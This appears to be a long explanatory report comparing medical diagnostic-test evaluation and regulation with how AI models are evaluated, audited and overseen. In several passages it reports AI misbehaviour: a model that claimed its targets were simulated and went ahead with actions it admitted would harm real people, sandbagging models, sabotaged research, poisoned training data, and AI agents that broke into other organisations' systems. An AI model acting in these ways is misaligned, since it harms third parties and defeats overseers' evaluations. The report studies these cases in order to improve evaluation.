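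Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend against dismissing these as false alarms. Investigating a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, they found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

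Their recommendation seems right for this model, since it had used the same excuse on the real internet. But the rates don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because Anthropic's automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the company doesn't know how often real users would create similar conditions.

### When to hold a model back

A probability doesn't settle whether to release the model. The developer also has to compare the cost of releasing a dangerous model (M, for a miss) with the cost of holding back a harmless one (F, for a false alarm). If the probability of danger is p, releasing has an expected cost of p × M and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Holding back is cheaper when

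p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The table shows the two evaluations from the earlier example at different thresholds.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Hold back above | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | Release after a pass, hold after a fail | Release after a pass, hold after a fail |
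| 50 times | 2.0% | Release after a pass, hold after a fail | Hold either way |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Hold either way | Hold either way |

Where the answer is "hold either way", the developer gains nothing from the evaluation, since the decision would be the same without it. The evaluation would need a sensitivity of at least 83% to justify release at the 1% threshold.

Nobody can calculate these harms precisely, and they fall on different people. A delay mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a dangerous release may harm people who never used the model. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm from a miss, the developer would treat a miss as only 10 times as bad. It would then release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

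Developers can hold a model back without abandoning it. About 70% of the models that fail the better evaluation are harmless, so the sensible response to a failure is usually a second, more specific test, as it is when a medical screening test is positive. If the second test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of the first test's, a model that fails both has a 97% chance of being dangerous.

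The consequences of missed cases and false alarms should also determine how much suspicion is enough to flag a case. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, asked auditors to judge whether a researcher had deliberately spoiled research. Flagging every case that auditors considered at least 54% likely to be sabotage would catch 51% of the sabotage, with a false alarm rate of 31%. Lowering the cut-off to 30% would catch 82% but raise the false alarm rate to 73%.

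If 5% of research were sabotaged, audits this inaccurate would be useful only in a narrow range, when a miss was between about 12 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm. The stricter cut-off would be better up to about 26 times, and the lower one from about 26 to 29. Beyond that, it would be better to treat all the research as suspect without asking the auditors.

### Accuracy and usefulness

A medical test can be accurate without helping patients, for instance if the disease has no treatment or the doctor would prescribe the same drug whatever the result. Researchers can find out whether a test helps by randomly assigning patients to be tested or not and comparing their health afterwards.

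Better detection doesn't always lead to a better outcome in AI either. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compared ways of finding maliciously altered examples in training data. In one comparison, the method that found more of them led to a slightly worse model after the suspect examples were removed and the model was retrained. In *AuditBench*, giving the agent summaries from another automated auditor reduced its success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries asked the model fewer questions of their own and often followed the other auditor's false leads.

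Conversely, a poor test can be a good treatment. Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to an evaluation question always brought out its full ability. This training was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, because the scores of harmless models sometimes rose too. But a developer that wants to know what its models can do could train them all this way without first working out which ones are sandbagging. They caution that the sandbagging planted in these models may have been easier to remove than real sandbagging would be.

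Researchers cannot randomly release dangerous models to see whether an evaluation prevents harm, but they could run a similar experiment in an auditing game. They would give the evaluation's results to some teams and not others, ask every team which models to release, and count the flawed models released and the harmless ones held back.

The auditors reached only one correct verdict out of five in the first phase of the sandbagging game, and their result looks even worse when judged this way. They would have released one of the two flawed models and held back all three harmless ones. Holding back all five without an audit would have produced the same three false alarms and stopped both flawed models.

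## How studies are reported and appraised

Readers can spot problems such as unrepresentative cases or unchecked negative results only if researchers describe what they did. In medicine, the main checklist for reporting these details is STARD, which two dozen journals published in 2003 and Bossuyt and colleagues updated in 2015. Its developers chose items to help readers judge whether a study was biased, applied to their own patients and justified its conclusions.

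### What STARD covers

Several items cover how patients were chosen. Authors state the eligibility criteria, where and when they found the patients, and whether they enrolled them consecutively, at random or by convenience. They also report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and what conditions the other patients had, which shows whether the study left out the hard cases.

Blinding matters in both directions, so authors state whether the people reading the new test knew the reference standard's result, and whether the people applying the reference standard knew the new test's result. In an AI study, the authors might state whether the doctors who checked a summary knew which model had written it.

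Authors must also distinguish cut-offs they fixed in advance from those they chose after seeing the results. Suppose a team tests five unrelated ways of detecting hallucinations on 20 answers, and none is better than guessing. There is about a one in four chance that at least one gets 14 or more right. If the team publishes only that one, readers will see an accuracy of at least 70% and cannot tell that it was luck.

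A flow diagram accounts for every case. For software that summarises hospital stays, it might contain these numbers:

| Stage | Stays |
|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,200 |
| No summary, because the record was too long | 80 |
| Summary checked by doctors | 1,120 |
| Doctors couldn't decide whether it had a serious error | 20 |
| Clear verdict | 1,100 |
| Serious error found | 22 |

The company could report an error rate of 2% (22 of 1,100). If all 20 undecided summaries contained serious errors, the rate would be 3.8% (42 of 1,120). The software also produced nothing for 80 of the longest stays, so between 8.5% and 10.2% of all stays had either no summary or one with a serious error. STARD has separate items for missing and indeterminate results because authors can otherwise drop them without readers noticing.

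Authors give a confidence interval for each accuracy figure. The EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy* advises readers to be cautious about imprecise estimates, which can encourage too much optimism.

### What STARD-AI adds

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts the STARD checklist to tests that use AI. It adds or modifies 18 items, following consultation with more than 240 people.

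Many of these concern data. Authors state where the data came from, how they processed it, who labelled it, and what experience the labellers had. They describe how they developed the system and how any outside data differs from the training data. They also discuss whether the target condition is distributed in their data as it is among the people the test is for.

Other items cover the intended users and their expertise, any analysis of errors and fairness, and access to data and code. Authors also report whether the system's outputs are stored and open to audit. Stored outputs are particularly useful for language models, because another team can regrade them after the developer has withdrawn the model.

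Filling in the checklist can make gaps visible. In one research team's filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the entries for intended sample size, registration, the study protocol and access to data are blank. The team may have had good reasons for leaving them blank, but readers can see what to ask about.

STARD-AI is designed for tests that classify patients, so it fits a tool that detects pneumonia better than one that writes clinical notes. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for health-care research on language models, also covers tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and which ones apply depends on the study's design and the model's task.

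### Judging the risk of bias

A reader who knows exactly what the researchers did still has to decide whether to believe the result. People who review many accuracy studies together often use a tool called QUADAS for this. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published the latest version, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026.

Reviewers using QUADAS-3 judge the risk of bias in four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. In the first three, they also judge applicability, meaning how well the study fits their own question. A study might give an unbiased estimate of a test's accuracy at a university hospital but still be a poor guide to its accuracy in a village clinic.

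The new version introduces the idea of an ideal test accuracy trial, the study that would best answer the reviewers' question. Reviewers compare the real studies with this ideal. According to the University of Bristol's guide to the tool, they describe the ideal trial once for each question, then draw a flow diagram for each study and judge each accuracy estimate separately.

The same method works for a hallucination claim. Suppose a company advertises that 2% of the discharge summaries its software writes for adults on general medical wards contain a serious false statement. An ideal trial of that claim might look like this:

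| Domain | Ideal trial |
|---|---|
| Participants | A random sample of 3,000 adults leaving general medical wards in a varied group of hospitals, including those with long stays or messy records. The company has used none of these records to develop the software. |
| Index test | The version and settings that customers will get, run once on each record. Doctors check the summary before anyone corrects it. |
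| Target condition | A false or unsupported statement that could change the patient's treatment, under a definition written before the trial. Two doctors independently check every summary against the full record without knowing which software wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Analysis | One result per patient. The company accounts for every patient, including those with no summary or no clear verdict, and calculates an interval that allows for differences between hospitals. |

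With 3,000 summaries and an error rate of 2%, the interval would be about half a percentage point either way, or somewhat wider allowing for differences between hospitals. If each check took five minutes, the first two doctors would spend 500 hours in total. A company might reasonably settle for less than the ideal trial, but comparing the two would show what it had given up.

Suppose the company asked doctors to check only the summaries that an LLM judge flagged, and the results matched the earlier example of 10,000 answers, with 25% of the flags correct and confirmed errors making up 1.6% of the total. The 25% figure has a low risk of bias from selective checking because doctors checked every flag, but the 1.6% figure has a high risk because nobody checked the other summaries. A reviewer using QUADAS-3 can trust the 25% figure and reject the 1.6% figure, whereas the previous version, QUADAS-2,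 gave one judgement for the whole study.

### Checklists for AI evaluations

The STREAM standard has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Most have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. For example, a developer must at least state how many questions the model answered. If these came from a longer test, full credit also requires the developer to state that test's length and explain how they chose the questions.

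NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, covers how to choose and run automated benchmarks on any subject and how to report the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the guide recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. In early December, NIST's list of announcements included no final version.

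The agency has meanwhile started on another kind of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on a draft about uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

One emerging practice in NIST's draft AI 800-2 is to publish transcripts, the full record of what a model did during a test. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers used transcripts to check AI customer-service agents for broken rules and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The agents' final scores would not have revealed this. The researchers also urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

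*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects information about models, benchmarks and test runs from existing databases and combines it into one record. The researchers automated this work partly because developers have rarely kept up with forms they must fill in by hand. If someone reports that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, a reader can use the record to trace the figure to a particular benchmark, MATH-500, and a set of results from Artificial Analysis.

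The table compares some of the information that each of these covers.

| | STARD-AI | STREAM | AI 800-2 (draft) | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use and users | The ability tested, and who might misuse it | What the test measures, and how people will use the results | Goals, and what the test measures |
| Choice of cases | Eligibility, and how authors enrolled participants | Number of questions, and how the developer chose any subset | Whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or through a proxy | How the test's creators developed its items |
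| Version and settings | Software version, and enough detail to repeat the test | Exact model version, active safeguards, and how testers drew out its abilities | Settings of the evaluation | Settings such as the prompt template and the limit on response length |
| Grading | Who labelled the data, and why authors chose the reference standard | Who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Finding and fixing faults in the evaluation | Scoring method and its validation |
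| Uncertainty | Precision of each estimate, such as a 95% interval | A measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Differences between scores from different organisations |
| Detailed results | Access to data and code, and whether outputs are stored | One example question and answer | Results for each question, and transcripts | Availability of data |

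STARD-AI is stricter than STREAM in some ways, because STREAM has no separate criterion for blinding, missing results or indeterminate results, all of which can change an error rate. But STREAM includes several items that would help someone decide whether to release a model. To meet them, the developer compares the model's score with human experts' scores or explains why it can't, reports how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and describes any notable disagreements about them.

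### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

Like Gringras, medical researchers can pre-register their hypotheses and planned analysis. Under STARD, authors should report the study's registration number and where to find the full protocol.

The most important thing to record before a safety evaluation may be how the developer will interpret each possible score. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, and that a higher score would require further testing. Without a registered threshold, a developer whose model scored 63% could find reasons to set the threshold at 65%. A developer could still change a registered threshold, but readers would know it had been changed.

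Developers might object that they weigh many results together and can't reduce the decision to fixed thresholds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests publishing an indicative set of results that would make the developer substantially raise its estimate of the risk. The developer could revise this set as it learned more. This seems a sensible compromise, since the purpose is to reveal changes of interpretation, not to forbid them.

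Evaluators often need to adjust their methods after an early run, perhaps because the model misunderstood the instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They could make these adjustments on a small set of practice questions, then keep the method unchanged for the remaining questions.

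Reuel and colleagues include pre-registration in their overall framework but leave it to separate registries, because their cards contain only details likely to appear in published material. A card therefore wouldn't show whether the developer had planned the analysis in advance.

### How much checklists have changed

Medicine's experience with STARD is only mildly encouraging. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations showing that studies reported an average of 1.4 more items (interval 0.7 to 2.2) after the first version appeared. *Diagnostic accuracy research in glaucoma is still incompletely reported* examined 106 studies published between 2003 and 2014 and found that the odds of reporting an item rose by about 3% a year. At that rate, an item that half of studies reported at the start would appear in about 57% ten years later.

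Many researchers don't appear to use the checklist. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* reviewed 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, of which only five mentioned following STARD. On average, the studies reported 19.7 of the checklist's 30 items.

Reporting has remained incomplete since the checklist became compulsory. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* compared studies published in 2015 and 2019 and found that the median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. Reporting may have been improving anyway, so the requirement may not have caused even this small increase.

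The items authors leave out can be the most useful ones. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies published in European Radiology?* found that the share of studies with a flow diagram rose from 21% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. But only 19% of the 2019 studies included a table of the new test's results against the reference standard, which readers need to recalculate the accuracy figures. Authors also described the new test better than the reference standard. Similarly, an AI developer could easily describe its model at length but say little about how it decided which answers were right.

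Reed and colleagues used STREAM to audit the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what concrete results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

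Individual evaluations did worse than that combined figure suggests. The best-reported evaluation in each report met the following number of criteria, at least in part:

| Model report | Criteria met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

The reports also had different strengths. For one test of virology skills, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies reported human scores but no labelled intervals. Each company could have improved its report by adding the information the others gave.

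The same test shows how a detail of the method can change a conclusion. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier version may have been unable to show the difference.

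Reed and colleagues had helped to write STREAM. The reports came out before it existed, so the developers were not ignoring it. The sample is small and now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

More recently, Reuel and colleagues examined database records covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The typical benchmark had information for only 10.7% of the fields in their framework that they could check. Some of the information missing from the databases may be in the original reports, and the 96.5% includes results missing only one setting. Even so, the gaps are far larger than those in medical studies.

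When reports omit evaluation settings, it is hard to explain why scores differ. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a given model's results on a given benchmark. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold about half the time.

### Complete reports of bad studies

A developer can follow a reporting checklist perfectly and still have run a bad study. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet STREAM even if the evaluation is seriously flawed, and that nobody should use the standard by itself to judge whether a model is safe.

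Even a bad study should be reported completely, so that readers can see its flaws. If a company explains that doctors checked only the summaries an LLM judge had flagged, a hospital can see why the error rate may be too low and ask for a random check of the others. It would have no reason to ask if it saw only the rate. Someone still has to appraise the study, and neither STREAM nor Evaluation Cards includes a judgement of the risk of bias in each result. Reviewers could adapt QUADAS-3 for this by describing an ideal trial for each type of AI claim.

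The number of completed items would be a poor substitute for appraisal. Suppose two reports each meet 27 of STREAM's criteria. One omits how long staff had to interpret the results, and the other omits whether anyone compared the automatic grader with human graders. Only the second omission leaves readers unsure whether the scores mean anything.

Checklists can also encourage vague answers. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions. For example, a developer asked how it made a test could reply with generalities, but it's harder to be vague about whether someone independently reviewed the answer key.

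### Hazardous details and secret questions

Publishing some details of a safety evaluation could help people cause harm. A question about modifying a virus might reveal which changes the evaluators consider dangerous, and the model's answer might explain how to make them. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may be trained on them.

McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave sensitive information out of the public report if they give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The developer confirms in its report that it has shared the information, and the third party provides a statement about it. The developer then gets the same credit as if it had published the details.

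A developer can often publish an example question with only the dangerous parts removed. In their own example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the name of the virus and the laboratory steps, but keep the task's structure and say that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question is much less likely to spoil a test than publishing all of them.

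Developers may also want to protect commercially valuable methods, such as how they get the best performance out of a model. Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent party could examine these methods and state publicly whether the testers followed good practice. The independent party should report what it examined and what it concluded. If it only confirmed that the developer had handed over some documents, readers would learn nothing about the quality of the evaluation.

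## Who checks the claims, before and after release

For the riskier medical tests, the law requires an outside examination before anyone can sell them. How thorough it is depends on the harm that a wrong result could do. As FDA's *Overview of IVD Regulation* points out, the safety of a test generally has little to do with physical contact, and depends on what false positives and false negatives do to patients' health. ("IVD" stands for in vitro diagnostic, a test on a specimen taken from the body.)

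### FDA's three classes

The FDA puts each type of test into one of three classes. *FDA's Total Product Lifecyle Approach to IVDs* (Schuck, 2024) gives the rough share of tests in each class and the FDA's targets for reviewing them.

| Class | Share of tests | Usual route to market | What the company has to show | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | 50% | Usually no review | That it follows general rules on quality, labelling and record-keeping | None |
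| II (moderate risk) | 45% | 510(k), if a similar test is already on the market | That its test is at least as safe and effective as the existing one | 90 days |
| | | De Novo, if there is no similar test | Reasonable assurance that the test is safe and effective for its intended use | 150 days |
| III (high risk) | 5% | Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, without relying on an existing test | 180 days |

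The targets count only the days when the application is with FDA. If FDA asks for a new study, the clock stops, and the company generally has up to 180 days to reply, or 360 for a premarket approval.

In a 510(k), the company compares its test with a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. Laboratory studies on clinical samples are usually enough. FDA rarely asks for a prospective study, which enrols new patients, but it often wants samples from people whose condition is well documented, to assess sensitivity and specificity or agreement. NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for In Vitro Diagnostics* (2024) says that a test based on proven technology may not need a clinical study.

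A test that passes De Novo review can serve as the predicate for later tests. FDA also publishes a summary of why it allowed a test onto the market, including the intended use and performance data, so hospitals don't have to rely on the company's advertising.

AI developers make this kind of comparison when they report that a new model hallucinates less than the last one. In medicine the comparison is useful because somebody has already reviewed the predicate. If nobody outside the company has measured the old model's error rate, customers learn only that the new model is better than a model of unknown quality.

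### Europe's rules

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) sorts tests into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Article 56 of the regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746*, 2017) requires three kinds of evidence. The table applies them to an antibody test and to a claim, based on exam-question results, that a language model gives good medical advice.

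| Evidence | Antibody test | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific validity | People who have had the infection produce these antibodies | Models that do better on exam questions give better advice |
| Analytical performance | The test detects the antibodies when they are in the sample | The benchmark marks exam answers correctly |
| Clinical performance | The results identify people who have had the infection | Members of the public make better decisions with the model's help |

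Developers mostly publish evidence for the middle row. Bean and colleagues tested the last row and found that people who used a model did no better than the control group at deciding what to do.

Under the IVDR, the company has to do a clinical performance study unless it can justify relying on other evidence. It also decides how much evidence is enough and has to defend that decision. For most tests, it has to convince a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to certify products. For tests in classes C and D, the company has to update its performance report at least once a year.

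Class D includes tests for screening donated blood and for some life-threatening infections. *From IVDD to IVDR* (Agrenius, Carnielli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an independent laboratory checks the products themselves. The company supplies samples of its test, and an EU reference laboratory has 60 days to report whether they perform as claimed. If the report is negative, the notified body stops the certification. After certification, the laboratory also checks samples from production batches.

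The European Commission chooses these laboratories, which can't have financial ties to the industry. In early 2026 there were still only five, covering six of the eight categories of class D tests. For the other two, notified bodies use substitutes such as watching the company run its own tests.

### The antibody tests of 2020

In March 2020 FDA largely stopped checking COVID-19 antibody tests before sale. These tests look for signs of a past infection, and officials wanted them quickly to find out how far the virus had spread. Under a policy of 16 March, a company could sell a test without authorisation if it had validated the test itself and notified FDA. Test reports had to state that FDA had not reviewed the test and that its results couldn't diagnose or exclude an infection. Only laboratories with suitable certification could use the tests.

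According to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*, 37 commercial manufacturers had notified FDA by the end of March, and 164 by the end of April. FDA listed their tests on its website, which made unreviewed products look official. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples of what followed. The company Bodysphere falsely announced that it had FDA's authorisation. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose current infections. Their manufacturer had advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%, so about four in five uninfected people would have tested positive.

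FDA changed its policy on 4 May. Shah and Shuren announced in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that manufacturers would have ten business days to apply for emergency authorisation and submit their data. FDA also required each company to try its test on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples and achieve at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

The government had also begun to run the tests itself. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), a federal research agency, assembled a panel of 30 frozen samples with antibodies and 80 without. In June FDA withdrew its authorisation of Chembio's test after it did poorly in NCI's evaluation. FDA had already reviewed that test, so checking the company's paperwork had not been enough to reveal the problem.

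By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its list, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert, but it had not recalled the kits already sold. That month two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy was "flawed" and that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have allowed the tests to be sold without review. They also wanted the government to set up independent testing before the next outbreak and to consider using it outside emergencies. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* reprints much of their article.

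Besides the policy, Shuren and Stenzel blamed government officials who promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, and insurance coverage for uses that the science didn't support, in a passage quoted by MedTech Dive. Companies could also sell tests for current infections after notifying FDA, but few did. Most of those companies sold products they had made themselves, and false claims were much less common than for antibody tests.

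Releasing a model with a system card is much like selling a test under the March 2020 policy, in that the developer tests its own model, describes its limitations and releases it. The few companies that build the leading models may be more like the makers of tests for current infections, since they know their products well and have reputations to protect. The many smaller companies that sell software built on someone else's model seem more like the sellers of antibody tests.

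### What 30 positive samples can show

A test that detected 27 of NCI's 30 positive samples would just meet the 90% standard for sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval around that result runs from 74% to 97%. The table shows how often tests of different quality would pass with 30 samples, and with the minimum of 100 that West and colleagues recommend.

| True sensitivity | Chance of detecting at least 27 of 30 | Chance of detecting at least 90 of 100 |
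|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 65% | 58% |
| 95% | 94% | 99% |

If the pass mark were 90% and 100 companies each submitted a test with a true sensitivity of 80%, about 12 of the tests would pass with 30 samples, and probably one or none would pass with 100. The larger panel wouldn't help a test whose true sensitivity is exactly at the pass mark.

The negative samples may matter even more, since few people had been infected in early 2020. A test that correctly gave negative results for 76 of the 80 negative samples would have a measured specificity of 95%, with a confidence interval from 88% to 98%. If its sensitivity is 90% and 5% of the population have antibodies, 71% of positive results would be correct at the top of that interval and 28% at the bottom.

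So NCI's panel could expose a very bad test, such as the one Laredo bought, but it couldn't establish that a test was good enough to tell individuals whether they had been infected. The panel was still valuable when samples were scarce. A small, independent set of secret questions could likewise expose very bad AI products. If a company advertised a 1% error rate and its software got 10 of 100 randomly chosen questions wrong, that would be enough to reject the claim.

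### Tests that FDA doesn't review

A US laboratory can avoid FDA's review by designing a test and running it in-house. In May 2024 FDA adopted a rule to bring these laboratory-developed tests under the same requirements as commercial ones. Laboratory groups sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025. FDA didn't appeal, and that September it restored the old wording of its regulations (Federal Register, 2025).

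Another federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, still regulates the laboratories. But two tests for the same disease, with the same claimed accuracy, can receive very different scrutiny depending on whether a company sells the test as a kit or a laboratory makes it for its own use. The same could happen with AI if regulators checked only products for sale. A hospital might use a general-purpose model to build its own software for summarising records, and there would be no advertised claim to examine.

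### The evidence behind AI medical devices

FDA reviews many AI devices, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of 903 devices that FDA had allowed onto the market by August 2024. About 97% had used the 510(k) route. The records described a clinical study for 505 devices. Only 12 of those studies were identifiable as randomised trials, and only 183 of the 505 devices had a published sensitivity.

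FDA may have seen data that it didn't publish, so these figures are a better guide to what a hospital can find out than to what FDA knew. But if a predicate had little clinical evidence behind it, a new device can match it under the 510(k) route and still have little. The article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes this criticism, and its title gives a more recent count.

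Poor evidence matters less if the devices work well anyway, and recalls are one way to check. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether manufacturers later recalled the same 903 devices.

| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
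| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. But manufacturers had recalled 12% of devices that included hardware and only 2% of those that were purely software, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI. The gap was much smaller after Ren and colleagues accounted for this and other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one, and their intervals overlapped almost completely.

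*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link among 950 devices. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period when FDA cleared the device, but not for whether it included hardware. The timing of the recalls is harder to explain away. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general, which suggests that some of the faults could have been found before release.

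### The case against stricter review

The cost of review can drive useful products off the market. The FDA estimated that its rule on laboratory-developed tests would have cost about $1.3 billion a year. The American Hospital Association told MedTech Dive that the rule would probably have led many hospital laboratories, particularly small ones, to stop offering safe and effective tests.

Europe's experience supports this concern. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's researchers, reports that an official evaluation of the EU's device rules found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, the EU has extended the deadlines for complying with the rules several times because notified bodies couldn't keep up with the work.

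In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the plan includes deadlines for notified bodies and would let them agree to some product changes in advance, as the FDA does through its change control plans. The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices from much of the EU's AI Act. The EU's governments and Parliament rejected that exemption in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, so AI medical devices in Europe remain subject to both sets of rules.

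Delay can also harm the people a review should protect. Suppose hospitals use a product to write 100,000 summaries a month, and 4% contain errors. A new version would probably cut this to 2%, but it has a one in ten chance of containing an undiscovered fault that would raise the rate to 10%. A three-month review would always find the fault.

If the new version is better, delaying it for review allows 6,000 errors that the new version would have prevented. There is a 90% chance of this, so the delay adds 5,400 expected errors. If the new version is faulty, releasing it without review adds 6,000 errors a month until somebody notices. There is a 10% chance of a fault, so this adds 600 expected errors a month. The review is therefore worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for more than nine months.

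Whether a long review before release is worthwhile depends on how well the company monitors its product afterward. If it checks a random sample of summaries every month, it would probably spot an increase from 4% to 10% very quickly, and a long review would do more harm than good. The argument against a long review is much weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, because monitoring can only detect harm after it has happened.

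### Who checks AI models in December 2026

The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to approve a general-purpose model before release. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

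The first big test of these powers concerns incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described an inquiry by the EU's AI Office in October and reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied, because it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December and that formal investigations could begin that month.

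Medical regulation covers this situation more clearly. If a study of an unapproved test poses a significant risk to patients, the company needs the FDA's approval before starting the study. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to dangerous evaluations, such as a hacking exercise in which the model might be able to reach the internet, whether or not the developer ever released the model.

Some developers have also invited outside evaluators in. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove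 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can examine things that no outsider could see, and the right to publish makes their findings much more useful to customers. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and the regulator can order it to change. A critical report from METR also lacks the legal force of a negative report from an EU reference laboratory, which stops a test from being certified. Delays to publication could matter a great deal too, because a warning that comes out two months after a release is of little use to a hospital that had to decide in the first week.

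The US government has tested AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements gave the government no power to block a release.

### Advertising claims

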